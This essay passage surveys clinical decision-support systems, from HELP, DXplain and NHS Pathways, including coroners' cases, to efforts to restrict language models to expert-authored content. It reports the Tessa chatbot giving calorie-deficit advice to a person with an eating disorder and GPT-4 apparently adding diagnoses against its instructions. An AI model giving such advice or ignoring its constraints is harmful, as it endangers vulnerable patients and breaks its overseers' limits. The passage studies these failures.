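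HELP did not spread easily. Gardner and colleagues mention high initial costs, a slow return on the investment, and staff who felt that their own hospital was unique. At the first hospital to install HELP after LDS, the manager in charge had a background in accounting, and within a year the system there was starting to look like a billing system. The organisation later put specialists in medical computing, mostly physicians, in charge at its major sites.

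In 1998 the builders were already planning to move HELP's functions to newer software. Becker's Hospital Review's *Intermountain Health goes live with Epic* reports that in September 2025 the parent organisation launched Epic's record system across its 33 hospitals, replacing one from Oracle Health. After each such change, staff must reconnect any older rules they want to keep to new codes and data, the step that went wrong with the amiodarone alert in Boston. But the knowledge can outlast the software. Relias Media's *Computer Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* notes that some of the antibiotic program's investigators went on to develop another program, TheraDoc.

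### DXplain and a permanent home

DXplain's continued use is harder to explain, because it resembles QMR and Iliad, which both fell out of use. Computer scientists at Massachusetts General Hospital developed it in 1984. It compares a patient's findings with thousands of disease profiles and gives the clinician a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Like QMR, it covers a wide range of medicine and requires someone to enter the findings.

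Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* reports a test of DXplain and two language models on 36 cases. DXplain's list included the correct diagnosis in 72% of cases (26 of 36) when the researchers entered laboratory results and 56% when they did not. With only 36 cases, the true rate for similar cases with laboratory results could plausibly lie anywhere between about 56% and 84%. The test measured whether a disease appeared on a list, so it doesn't show how often doctors using DXplain help or harm their patients.

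DXplain differs most obviously from its old competitors in who maintains it. QMR went to a company that stopped updating it when sales fell, and Iliad lost its place when its supporters retired. DXplain has stayed with the hospital's Laboratory of Computer Science, whose researchers have kept developing it for four decades. This doesn't prove that the laboratory is why DXplain survived, but a hospital can keep funding a program that would not survive on subscriptions.

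### NHS Pathways

NHS Pathways, in use since 2005, is far larger than any of these. It supplies the questions asked on 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems, and more than half of the country's 999 emergency call services also use it. NHS England (2026), which runs the system, reports over 2.5 million assessments a month by telephone, online and in person.

The person who answers a 111 call is usually a "health advisor", who is trained in the system but is not a clinician. The advisor asks the questions on the screen, beginning with signs of immediate danger. If the answers suggest that the caller's life is at risk, the program sends an ambulance. Otherwise it moves on to less urgent symptoms until it reaches an outcome, called a disposition, without attempting a diagnosis. NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* explains that a disposition specifies the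 skills the patient needs and how soon, such as speaking to a clinician within two hours.

NHS 111's public website, *Check your symptoms*, limits its advice to half a dozen kinds, from getting emergency help to "look after yourself at home". A defender of closed output sets might propose almost exactly this list as harmless, so nearly all the danger lies in giving someone the wrong item. The website also tells people to call instead if they are asking about a child under five or have complex care needs. A limit like this helps with coverage because people know a child's age but may not know that a symptom is unusual.

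Paramedics, nurses and doctors write and maintain the questions. An independent group hosted by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, the joint body of Britain's specialist medical colleges, oversees the safety of the outcomes. NHS England's *Clinical safety and governance* describes a log in which staff assign priorities to serious incidents, near misses, referrals to coroners and requests for changes.

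A new release appears about every 12 weeks, and every advisor and clinician has to complete training on it. Some releases include changes prompted by new health service arrangements rather than medical discoveries. In March 2024, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update* (2024), the system's authors revised the outcomes for shingles, earache and impetigo because pharmacists could now supply antibiotics for them. Until then, sending these patients to a family doctor had been correct advice. None of the early expert systems had an organisation that could review and release new content on this schedule for twenty years.

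The service supplements its questions with clinicians, who must be available at all hours to help an advisor during a call, and managers, who audit a sample of calls every month. Advisors learn to hand over any call that goes beyond their knowledge, with the motto "If in doubt, shout." This protects patients whose cases seem strange to the advisor, but a caller whose problem sounds ordinary may never reach a clinician.

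### Two deaths and the questions behind them

Coroners in England must write a report when an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths, and the organisation that receives it must reply within 56 days, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Two of these reports show how NHS Pathways handles information that its questions do not cover.

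In *Theo Tuikubulau*, the coroner Wiltshire describes a three-year-old boy in Devon who died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother had called both 999 and 111 in the days before his death. She said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. The local 999 service used a triage system called MPDS, which put this description in category 1, the most urgent ambulance category. The 111 service used a different one, NHS Pathways, which put it in category 2.

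NHS England explained to the coroner that MPDS counts a child's breathing as ineffective if the caller mentions blue skin or lips. NHS Pathways did not ask about blueness, so reporting it could not trigger a more urgent response. The mother had told the advisor about a sign that might have mattered, but the program could not use it, just as INTERNIST-1 could not use the timing of a fever.

The inquest jury found that missed opportunities for earlier care had contributed to the boy's death, but did not single out the ambulance category. The difference between the two systems shows that two groups of experts can write different answers to the same life-or-death question. It does not prove that category 2 was wrong, since putting more calls in category 1 makes other patients wait. NHS England said it would review the difference, but in January 2026 the coroner issued a report because the two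 systems still did not match.

The second case concerns Muluembet Yohanes, who died in February 2025 and had recently had brain surgery. A call on 31 January had ended with advice to speak to a clinician within two hours. The London Ambulance Service later recommended adding neurosurgery to the guidance that helps advisors choose between the "head injury" and "vomiting" questions. NHS England declined, saying it could not add a question for "every single possible scenario" and that the system checks for dangerous symptoms instead.

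Asking about symptoms is a reasonable answer to the coverage problem. Confusion or drowsiness is alarming after any operation, so a few questions can protect patients whose histories nobody foresaw. But the questions help only once the danger has produced a symptom they cover.

NHS England pointed to two further safeguards. Advisors can choose a special route for callers who already have a plan from their doctors, including people who have just left hospital. This depends on someone realising that the hospital stay is relevant, so NHS England is reviewing the training. The questions about vomiting also ask whether the patient has had an operation in the past seven days, but someone who had one eight days ago would truthfully answer "no". The program may also reach an outcome before it gets to this question. The earlier questions generally lead to more urgent care, which lowers the risk, but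 the next clinician may not learn about the operation.

The NHS Pathways team formally received the case on 30 July 2026, 17 months after the death, and reviewed it the next day. Frequent releases can correct a mistake quickly only once the authors know about it. It is unclear whether a different question would have saved either patient.

### Rare errors among millions of calls

Coroners' reports can reveal faults in NHS Pathways, but two deaths can't establish how often it goes wrong. Coroners investigate deaths, so their reports leave out patients who recovered despite bad advice and the very large number who got good advice.

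Under-triage means directing someone to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage means directing them to more urgent care. To measure how often either happens, researchers have to follow callers after the call and find out how ill they were. NHS Pathways handles 2.5 million assessments a month, or about 30 million a year. If it dangerously under-triaged one in 100,000, that would be about 300 people a year, but a health advisor could work for years without encountering one.

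The authors could reduce under-triage by making the questions more cautious. If this sent an extra 1% of callers to emergency departments, it would add 300,000 visits a year, and some seriously ill patients would wait longer. Any safety figure for the system needs both the under-triage and over-triage rates, because a fall in under-triage could mean that the questions had improved or merely that they sent more people to hospital.

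NHS Pathways was still in use across 111 services in August 2026, but another triage tool may soon operate alongside it. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that the government plans to add an AI tool to the NHS App to direct patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department. The government expects it to reach 200,000 patients in the first year and all users by April 2028. People can already answer 111's questions about their symptoms through the same app (NHS, 2020), so the new tool will do a very similar job.

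### What goes with survival

Five features seem likely to help a system last: a narrow scope, data from instruments, a paid maintainer, a place in existing work, and a person who checks the output. The table compares the surviving systems with three that fell out of use.

| System | Narrow scope? | Source of data | Maintainer | Place in existing work | Does a person check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
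| PUFF | Yes | Laboratory instruments | Hospital's computer staff | Part of the laboratory report | Yes |
| Electrocardiogram programs | Yes | Electrodes on the patient | Manufacturers | Printed on the tracing | Usually |
| SmartCare | Yes | Ventilator sensors | Manufacturer | Built into the ventilator | Not for each adjustment |
| HELP | No, but each rule was narrow | Laboratory, monitors and nurses | Hospital and university team | Part of the patient record | Yes, for its advice |
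| DXplain | No | Clinician | Hospital research laboratory | Separate consultation | Yes |
| NHS Pathways | No, but it has few kinds of outcome | Caller's answers | NHS England | Structures the call itself | Only for some calls |
| MYCIN (dropped) | Yes | Doctor | Research team, until 1978 | Separate consultation | Yes, as planned |
| QMR (dropped) | No | Doctor | Company, until 2001 | Separate consultation | Yes |
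| PEIRS (dropped) | Yes | Laboratory computer | Pathologist | Part of the laboratory report | Yes |

In every system that stayed in use except DXplain, the data arrive without extra work for a doctor. Instruments supply the data in only some of these systems. On a 111 call, an advisor has to question the caller anyway, so using the program takes little additional effort. Neither narrow scope nor having a person check the output distinguishes the systems that stayed in use from the three that were dropped, since all three had such a check or planned one.

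Each surviving system has had someone to maintain it, whereas MYCIN and QMR lost their maintainers. But use may also lead to maintenance, because hospitals and companies are more willing to pay for a program that people rely on. PEIRS had all five features and still went out of use when its hospital changed information systems, while DXplain has lasted without most of them. The comparison covers nine systems, chosen because they are well known, so it can suggest why some stayed in use but can't establish the reasons.

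The systems that stayed in use also tend to do a different kind of job from the one MYCIN's builders had in mind. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommended problems hard enough that practitioners often turn to textbooks or experts. PUFF instead took over reports that its specialists could already write but found tedious, and HELP reminded surgeons to do something they already knew they should do. People had an immediate reason to use these programs, which saved time or caught lapses.

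This kind of work is also easier to supervise. A lung specialist can spot a mistake in PUFF's report at a glance, but a doctor who consults QMR about a baffling case would find it harder to spot one. NHS Pathways lacks this advantage because its health advisors are not clinicians and can't be expected to notice a medically wrong outcome. The caller's safety therefore depends more on the questions.

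## Language models held to expert-authored content

The systems described so far could give only the outputs that their authors had entered. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, composes its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains that it calculates the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next, given the words so far. Software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, possible replies of 100 words, including every piece of bad medical advice that fits in that length. Training can make such advice very improbable but not impossible. Older clinical prediction models instead estimate a class, probability or risk that their developers defined beforehand, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes.

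Developers can try to restore the old restriction in four ways:

- The model only selects from replies that experts have written.
- The model reads the case, and an authored program makes the decision.
- The model writes an answer, and software checks it against authored rules.
- The model has to answer in a fixed format.

### Selecting pre-written replies

If software can display only replies that experts wrote in advance, its output is as certain to come from the expert-written set as MYCIN's was. Choosing the right reply depends on how well the system understands the person.

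In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared two versions of Woebot, a chatbot that offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. All of them worked for the company that made it. In a two-week trial that began in October 2023, they randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted version or to one that used language models. Each version gave users an interpretation of their problem. Users said the scripted version had understood them 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the generative one. Satisfaction was similar in both groups.

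Some systems use pre-written replies only for risky questions. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* describes a chatbot that answers patients' clinical questions with replies from a fixed list but uses a language model to respond freely to small talk. A classifier sorts messages into the two categories. It mislabeled "Should I remove my dentures?" and a question about what to do if the tongue or lips go numb as small talk. Such mistakes send medical questions to the language model, which can write anything, so patients get a pre-written answer only when the classifier labels their question correctly.

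### How Tessa began to improvise

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it with money from the National Eating Disorders Association. The team wrote every reply in advance because they thought AI was not ready for these patients. "It couldn't go off the rails," Fitzsimmons-Craft recalled in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the scripted Tessa reduced weight concerns in two small studies but, much like the scripted Woebot, was "limited in understanding and responding appropriately".

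Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA, carried out what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a systems upgrade in 2022. The upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This may be ordinary advice for some people trying to lose weight, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA disabled the chatbot less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

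The specialists who had written the replies did not control the software that delivered them. Whether the software delivers only expert-written replies depends on which version is running, so someone has to check again after each upgrade, just as the Boston hospital needed to recheck its amiodarone alert when the drug's code changed.

The script may also have been at fault. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity had complained that Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over chips. Rauws said this advice came from pre-written text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it. If Rauws is right, Tessa's pre-written responses included advice that a specialist considered harmful.

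Woebot closed for different reasons. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the company would retire the app on 30 June, eight years after its launch. According to Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), founder Alison Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. These were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and it then also faced a lack of FDA guidance on how to test products based on language models. Neither reason concerns harm to users, so Woebot's closure, like QMR's, reveals little about the safety of its advice.

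### A model that reads while another program decides

QMR and MYCIN required doctors to type in findings one at a time. A language model could instead extract the findings from the doctor's notes and pass them to the program that makes the decision.

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built such a system for suspected appendicitis in children. The language model fills in a fixed list of items, such as temperature, white-cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. Software discards implausible values, and a separate program calculates the risk. That program was trained on patient records, but one that applies expert-written rules could replace it.

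Bateni and Abdolali tested the system on data from two groups of children at German hospitals. It missed fewer cases of appendicitis than language models that made the diagnosis themselves, and it was more stable when the sentences in a note were reordered. However, they generated the notes from structured records, so the language model did not have to handle the misspellings and odd abbreviations found in real notes.

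The program always makes the same decision from the same findings, but the language model can get the findings wrong. If the model records a temperature of 39.2°C as 37.2, the software accepts the value because anything from 35 to 42 passes. The check can also discard a true value, because it can't distinguish an unusual patient from a reading error. It treats a white-cell count below 3 billion per litre as missing, so if chemotherapy had reduced a child's count to 1 billion, the program would not receive it.

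The decision also has to reach the doctor unchanged. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a rule engine concludes that a patient probably has Alzheimer's disease, and a language model then drafts a plan that includes a drug to start if further tests confirm the diagnosis. The rule did not choose the drug, so the riskiest part of the output falls outside the expert-authored structure.

### Checking answers against rules

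In Woebot's generative version, a language model wrote the replies, and software checked each one for banned words and the right format before the user saw it. The model's instructions forbade it to diagnose or give medical advice. If a classifier detected that a user might intend to harm themselves or someone else, the message did not go to the model. After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules.

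Zero violations in 2,207 replies is a good result, but it does not guarantee safety. Even if the replies are treated as independent, the true rate could be up to about one in 740, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that sent a million replies a day would break its rules more than 1,300 times daily. The trial also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to do so, who are among the users a bad reply could hurt most.

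One reply followed every rule but was still unsuitable. When a user typed only that they felt hungover, the chatbot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The rules banned diagnoses and offensive language, but the people who wrote them had not thought to ban cheerful remarks about heavy drinking.

Software can guarantee that a rule is followed only if it can reliably recognise violations. If the model has to enter a drug and a dose in separate fields, a rule can block every dose above a ceiling. Violations are harder to recognise in ordinary prose. A ban on the phrase "calorie deficit" would have stopped one of Tessa's suggestions but not "eat a little less than you burn". Recognising that these mean the same thing takes another language model, which is not guaranteed to judge correctly.

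Developers can at least tune such a model to err on the safe side. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* describes a system in which a language model sorts patients' questions before another part answers them. Of the questions the model sorted wrongly, 93% went into a more cautious category than necessary. This reduces the danger, but the other 7% went into one that wasn't cautious enough.

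### Fixing only the format

Developers can also require an answer in a set form, such as a diagnosis followed by the evidence for it. Software can enforce this by giving zero probability to any word that would break the format. If the diagnosis field accepts only names from an expert's list, the model is again selecting pre-written outputs. If a field accepts any text, the format does not prevent medical errors, such as a dose of 5,000 milligrams where 500 is correct.

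A format can make an answer look more rule-based than it is. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a design for clinics with few resources in which a language model suggests diagnoses and the system then attaches a logical statement to each one, such as "fever and cough imply pneumonia". The statement resembles one of MYCIN's rules, but the system writes it for that patient to fit a diagnosis the model has already proposed. It helps a practitioner see which symptoms the model connected with the disease, but it can't show that the connection is sound, because no expert approved the rule beforehand.

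Telling a model to stay within a list is a weaker safeguard than enforcing that limit. Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, gave GPT-4 the ranked diagnoses that Isabel Pro, a commercial descendant of ISABEL, had produced for 201 cases. They told it to reorder each list without adding anything. The correct diagnosis was then in the top ten for 72% of cases, up from 65%. But Isabel Pro's lists had contained the correct diagnosis in 175 cases, and the reordered lists contained it in 186. Reordering a list can't add a diagnosis to it, so either GPT-4 added diagnoses despite its instructions or the scoring was inconsistent. When Bridges and colleagues repeated the request, the correct diagnosis kept its rank in only 79 of the 201 cases.

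The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Membership | Selection | Coverage | Currency | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects pre-written replies | Holds while the software can display nothing else | Depends on the model | Fails if no reply suits the case and the model doesn't decline | Authors must revise the replies | Not secured |
| Model reads, authored program decides | Holds if the decision reaches the user unchanged | Depends on the program's rules | Limited by the program's vocabulary | Authors must revise the program | Less typing, but the model can misread |
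| Rules check the model's answer | Holds only for faults the rules can recognise | Depends mostly on the model | Depends mostly on the model | Both the model and the rules can go out of date | Not secured |
| Fixed format | Covers only the form, unless every field has a closed list | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Not secured |

### DXplain and its newer rivals

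Restricting a language model to expert-authored content may make it less accurate. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with two language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. Each system produced 25 possible diagnoses per case.

| System | Correct diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
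|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 58% | 39% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and DXplain's own laboratory ran the test. DXplain also had more human help than the language models, which received the cases as written. Six doctors picked out the findings for DXplain, and two of the researchers translated them into its vocabulary. The doctors agreed on nearly all the findings in a case but much less on which ones were relevant. In a sample of cases, about half of the findings that any doctor marked as relevant were marked by only one doctor out of three.

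All 36 diseases were in DXplain's knowledge base, yet it missed nine of them in every version of the test. In one case, DXplain's profile of the disease lacked a blood protein that the patient had. In another, DXplain counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against a tear in the aorta. The language models listed six of the nine, so the three systems together found 33 of the 36 diagnoses. However, a doctor using all three might have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case. Feldman and colleagues want to combine the two kinds of system by having a language model extract the findings for DXplain, but have reported only preliminary work on this.

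The models in that comparison dated from early 2024 and have long been superseded. In October 2026 *Science* published a test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 83% correctly, compared with about 36% for doctors who were allowed to look things up, according to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes these doctors as general physicians, so specialists might have done better.

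MAI-DxO assigns one language model the roles of five doctors: one proposes diagnoses, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one monitors cost, and one checks the work. In one case, a patient had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders. MAI-DxO linked the patient's bleeding gums to stomach surgery and a lack of fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The roles, written by the system's designers, organise the investigation without limiting the conclusion, much as the structured form did in the Leeds trials.

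INTERNIST-1's developers had rejected 23 of 42 cases from the same journal because a diagnosis was missing from the program's list. A language model isn't limited to such a list, so it can cover more diagnoses. However, its training data may have included the published cases, so its score could be lower on new patients. An accuracy of 83% also means about 50 wrong answers in 304 cases.

Satalkin (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested a specialised system, Doctorina, on 150 invented consultations in Polish. Its first diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82% of them, against 57% for eight physicians. General-purpose models came close, with Kimi K3 ranking second on diagnosis and Claude Opus 5 scoring slightly higher than Doctorina on managing the patient.

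Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study of 21 models on 29 cases. All of the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had complete information, but they failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, so the study probably understates what the models can do. The weakness still matters for safety, since a doctor needs to know early that meningitis is possible, even if influenza is more likely.

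### Cyc as a source of trustworthy answers

Some researchers want to recover the safety argument by making AI reason from written knowledge. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models produce plausible text that may be false, and propose combining them with Cyc, the collection of everyday knowledge that Lenat's team had been writing for four decades. Cyc can list every step behind a conclusion and the source of every fact. The two systems could also check each other. A user would distrust a language model's answer if Cyc found no argument for it, and Cyc's conclusion if hardly anything in human writing resembled it.

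Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default. From rules such as "people love their children", it can conclude that a parent who sees a daughter take her first step is smiling. Lenat and Marcus call this kind of reasoning a strong argument rather than a proof, because each rule has exceptions. Cyc's arguments are often a hundred steps long. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, the probability that all hundred hold would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Cyc can reach more reliable conclusions by weighing several arguments for and against them, but then it is weighing evidence, as MYCIN did.

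Cyc may also fail to find a conclusion that follows from its knowledge base. Lenat noticed that its general theorem prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. Over 1,100 specialised methods now do the reasoning. They are much faster, but they can miss a reason to avoid a drug even when the knowledge base implies one.

Of the five conditions, the proposal helps most with membership, because a hospital could withhold any answer that Cyc cannot support. Selection remains uncertain because the rules have exceptions. Coverage is open to Brachman and Levesque's objection that no quantity of everyday facts makes a system apply the right one at the right time. Keeping the knowledge current would take a lot of work, since Cyc took 2,000 person-years to write, about 40 times as much as INTERNIST-1. If a hospital records a penicillin allergy as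 an allergy to penicillamine, Cyc will reason correctly from a false fact.

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after the date on the paper. Other groups have since tried the combination on a smaller scale. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract symptoms from a description and logical rules to rank the diseases. On one set of artificial cases, the top-ranked disease was correct 44.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. Clinicians can edit the rules, but the language model also proposes new ones, and the software adds those that the model scores highly enough, so a diagnosis may depend on a rule that no expert has seen.

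Fan and colleagues describe the diagnoses as formally verifiable. Under one of their sample rules, the program diagnoses stable angina if exertion brings on chest pain, the patient has a risk factor, and the program has no record of raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. There is also no such record if nobody has measured the patient's troponin. The program would therefore use only valid steps to derive stable angina for someone who might be having a heart attack.

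### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious programme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm without ruling harm out.

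Take a program that sets the rate $R$ of a drug infusion. In a simple world model, the drug settles at a concentration $C$ that depends on the patient's clearance $CL$, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour:

$$C = \frac{R}{CL}$$

Suppose the specification requires $C$ to stay below 10 milligrams per litre, and the world model assumes that every patient clears at least 2 litres an hour. The verifier can then prove that any rate below 20 milligrams an hour is safe for every patient the model describes, however the AI chose the rate. This covers far more than a list of approved doses would. But a patient with failing kidneys might clear only 1 litre an hour, and a rate of 19 milligrams an hour would then bring the drug to 19 milligrams per litre, almost twice the limit. The proof would still be correct, because it applies only to patients who clear at least 2 litres an hour.

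Andrew Dickson made the general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and that nobody has a description of people, bodies and societies accurate enough for a proof to give a strong guarantee about the real world. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough. Fox and Thomson had said much the same about medical knowledge two decades earlier.

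Supporters can answer that a world model may include uncertainty. The infusion program could allow for a range of clearances and choose a rate safe for 99.9% of them. It could also measure the drug in the patient's blood and stop the infusion if the level rises faster than predicted, much as SmartCare reverses an unsuitable change. Such monitoring would help much less with a decision to send someone home.

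Since 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Better tools for writing proofs would strengthen the verifier and make it practical to check that an AI's choices satisfy the selection condition as the specification defines it. The world model and the specification still depend on people, who have to decide which patients the model describes, revise it when bacteria or treatments change, and predict what a nurse will do when the alarm sounds.
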